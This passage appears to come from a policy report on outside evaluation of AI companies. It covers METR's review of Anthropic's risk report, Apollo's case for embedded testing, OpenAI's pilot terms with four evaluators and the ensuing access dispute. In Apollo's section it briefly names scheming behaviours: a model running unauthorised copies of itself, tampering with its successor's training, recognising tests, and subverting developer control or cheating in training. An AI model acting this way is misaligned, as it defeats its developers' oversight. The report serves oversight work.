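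METR could still correct the impression left by one of Anthropic's public statements, because Anthropic had given it the private version of the company's August 2026 risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, though by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2.

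In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording was not false, but only someone who had read the private report could have told the public how close the estimate was to 2.

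### Why test a model before it is finished

Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether models secretly work against their developers, thinks outside evaluators should work within the companies. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late, because companies use their models internally long before selling them and a model could do serious harm in that period. For example, it might run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor.

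Many risks depend on the company as much as on the model. Testing the model does not show whether the company's monitors cover every internal use, or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. The finished model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo cites the Hugging Face breach as a case that final testing could not have caught, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

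That example supports the argument well, since customers could not use the main model involved. Voting machines are different because they can't change an election while they are still at the factory, so a laboratory that examined the finished system could in principle find every flaw that would matter on election day. Apollo would get more work if companies accepted its argument, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

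Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) turns the argument into four claims that a developer should be able to support:

1. Training did not reward attempts to subvert the developer's control.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such attempts.
3. The model never made such an attempt during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, the developer would detect it.

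Each claim requires different evidence. The first depends on the training data and on which behaviours earned rewards. One log entry could disprove the third, but supporting it would require records from every way the company uses the model.

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said they would welcome outside evaluators with access like an employee's. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, responded with a public letter whose signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the coalition asked for evaluators to have the same access to systems, data, tools and offices as internal assessors. It also asked for a way to reach the company's board, freedom to publish results and protection from retaliation.

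Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research laboratory, and Goodfire specialises in interpreting the internals of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the pilots' terms, and Transluce published its own terms.

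| Evaluator | Task | Time or stage | Access announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Check for subversion in training, tests and internal use | Six people for four months | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and staff |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First of two planned assessments | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
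| Transluce | Check how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, their raw chain of thought, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Goodfire | Analyse model internals to monitor and debug training | Continuing collaboration | Model internals |

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. During reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results, so this stage is a likely one for it to learn to cheat. Within the chosen run, METR can set its own priorities and decide which experiments to try next.

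Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the conditions. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI provides computing power and equipment and must approve each team member. Transluce can ask for more access during the work. OpenAI decides each request, and Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected the conclusions.

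Transluce controls the text of its report, although OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. The Hugging Face breach mainly involved a model of this kind.

The full version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also bring complaints to the committee. Of these arrangements, this is the closest to California's confidential appendix, because someone with authority over the company's managers will see all the evidence. But the committee is part of the organisation being examined, while California's officials did not work for the vendors.

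Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo also needs a formal statement from OpenAI to publish anything based on conversations with employees, unless it can establish the point independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal.

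The rule about conversations helps prevent errors, since an employee may be mistaken or an evaluator may misunderstand a casual remark. But it also gives the company a great deal of control over what its staff can reveal. An engineer who tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning may have no document to prove it, and those managers may not want to confirm it.

Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz welcomes the extra help but thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator has an awkward relationship with a company that has considered buying it.

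These terms are better than OpenAI's earlier ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from contracts for pre-release tests. Evaluators needed written approval to publish, and both the contract's terms and anything they discovered through an unreleased model were confidential. An evaluator might therefore not have been free to explain why its report left something out. OpenAI paid some evaluators and gave others free use of its models, but said payment never depended on the results.

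Evaluators may also want to keep their tests secret from the company. One company in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) offered to keep no records of evaluators' conversations where technically feasible, but warned that this was not always possible before release.

### Apollo's complaint

Less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the pilot, Apollo said publicly that OpenAI had narrowed it. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access the company intended to give. He also said OpenAI was disappointed that Apollo was trying to influence its decisions while discussions continued. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, quotes both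 statements.

The two statements are less contradictory than they sound. Chen spoke of initial access, so OpenAI may have planned to begin with a small part of the assessment and add more later. Meinke complained that OpenAI treated that part as the whole assessment. Without the contract and the messages between the two sides, outsiders cannot tell who is right.

The November announcement gives Apollo's complaint some support. For the first stage alone, OpenAI had promised selected "models and training checkpoints" and records of flagged behaviour, which is considerably more than one part of one model's training. But the word "selected" left the choice of models and checkpoints open, which may be why the two sides expected different things.

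Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, judged the access insufficient to assess the claims in Apollo's pilot. Apollo's four claims also suggest that it was insufficient. Apollo's team had access to one part of one model's training, so it could look for rewards that encouraged subversion there. It could say little about the rest of the training, and nothing about whether OpenAI's other models had attempted subversion during internal use. More staff would not help much. If all six people worked full-time for four months, they would put about 100 person-weeks into the pilot, roughly twice the time California's team put into Sequoia's code.

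According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already said that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Transluce also wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz sees the whole programme as a retreat from what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised on 12 September, but thinks it plausibly meets the company's commitments under the White House accord.

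The discussions had not ended by 5 December. California had avoided this kind of dispute by putting the final criteria for its review into a contract that anyone could read. An AI company could similarly list the models, training stages and records that evaluators will get, even if it identifies the confidential ones only by code name.

### Reasons for limiting access

AI companies have more reason for caution than voting machine vendors did. Besides guarding trade secrets, they have to worry that others will train imitations of their models. A model's raw chain of thought is particularly useful for this, which may be why OpenAI limited the number of passages in the Hugging Face report. Records of real use can contain users' private conversations. Each additional person with deep access is another possible target for thieves or foreign intelligence services.

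These are good reasons to control what information leaves the building, but weaker reasons to restrict what a few vetted people may read inside it, since a competitor gains little from a training log that an auditor has read but cannot copy. The auditor might later join that competitor, but a waiting period like the one in OpenAI's rules for the pilots can reduce this risk.

Staff time may be a more practical reason for a narrow scope. Engineers have to find the records, explain them and answer questions, often when they are busiest. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge this burden in the Hugging Face case. For this reason, a company could reasonably start with one training run, as long as it didn't present the result as an assessment of all its models.

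### The right to describe the limits

Apollo Research uses the term "meta-transparency" for an evaluator's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and considers it an essential part of the pilot. This right has already let METR's readers know that most of the best evidence is missing, and let the public learn of Apollo's dispute while there was still time to settle it. It may also discourage unnecessary redactions, because the company knows that readers will hear about them.

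But knowing that evidence is missing does not help a reader judge the conclusion. If METR had misread one of the hidden graphs, nobody outside METR and Anthropic could find the mistake, even if METR had described the redactions accurately. In Ohio, by contrast, a second person confirmed each flaw before it went into the report, and state officials did not have to rely on the vendor to tell them whether the reviewers were right.

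The right also works only if evaluators are willing to use it. METR and Apollo need the companies' cooperation for future work, and Chen's response shows that speaking up can cause friction. Some influences are also hard to disclose. Evaluators can count the passages a company removed, but they can't easily describe a sentence they themselves softened to keep the company willing to talk.

Two additions would make the right more useful. A second team, chosen by someone other than the company, could read the unredacted report and state whether the evidence supports it. The company could also agree to release most of the redacted evidence after a fixed time. In one of the contract extracts that OpenAI published in 2025, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. Because the field moves fast, many details that could help a competitor today may be of little use by then. Outsiders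 could then check how well the auditors had judged the evidence.

### Researchers without an invitation

Some of the most important findings about voting machines came from people no vendor had invited, and vendors sometimes tried to stop them. In New Jersey's presidential primary of February 2008, some Sequoia machines printed totals that did not match each other. Union County planned to send machines to Ed Felten and Andrew Appel, two computer scientists at Princeton, but dropped the plan after a Sequoia executive emailed them in March. The executive wrote that the examination would violate Sequoia's licence agreement and that the company had hired lawyers to stop any infringement of its intellectual property.

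Appel got access a few months later, because a court hearing a separate lawsuit over the state's voting machines ordered it. His team reported in October 2008 that someone could install fraudulent software on the machine in about seven minutes by replacing a single chip. Without the lawsuit, Sequoia's threat might well have prevented the examination instead of just delaying it.

AI researchers have only partial legal protection. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main computer crime law against people doing security research in good faith. Companies can still sue, and it is unclear how far "security" covers tests for bias or harmful advice. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to exempt research into such problems from the ban on getting around digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies'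 control over their own platforms. Such decisions last three years, so this one still applied in 2026.

That control gives AI companies less need for legal threats. A county could lend a voting machine to a professor even if the vendor objected, but an AI company can close a researcher's account. Researchers can still study open-weight models on their own computers, but to study closed models they need the company to tolerate their work, even if they have broken no law.

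Companies invite outsiders to report flaws. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a vulnerability report within three business days, and asks the researcher not to publicise the details while it works on a fix. This request is reasonable for an ordinary software error, which the company can usually correct. It suits flaws in a model's behaviour less well, because further training may reduce a flaw without removing it, and the researcher and the company may disagree about when the fix is finished. California, by contrast, published its voting system findings in general terms while the flaws were still there, so that counties could take precautions before the next election.
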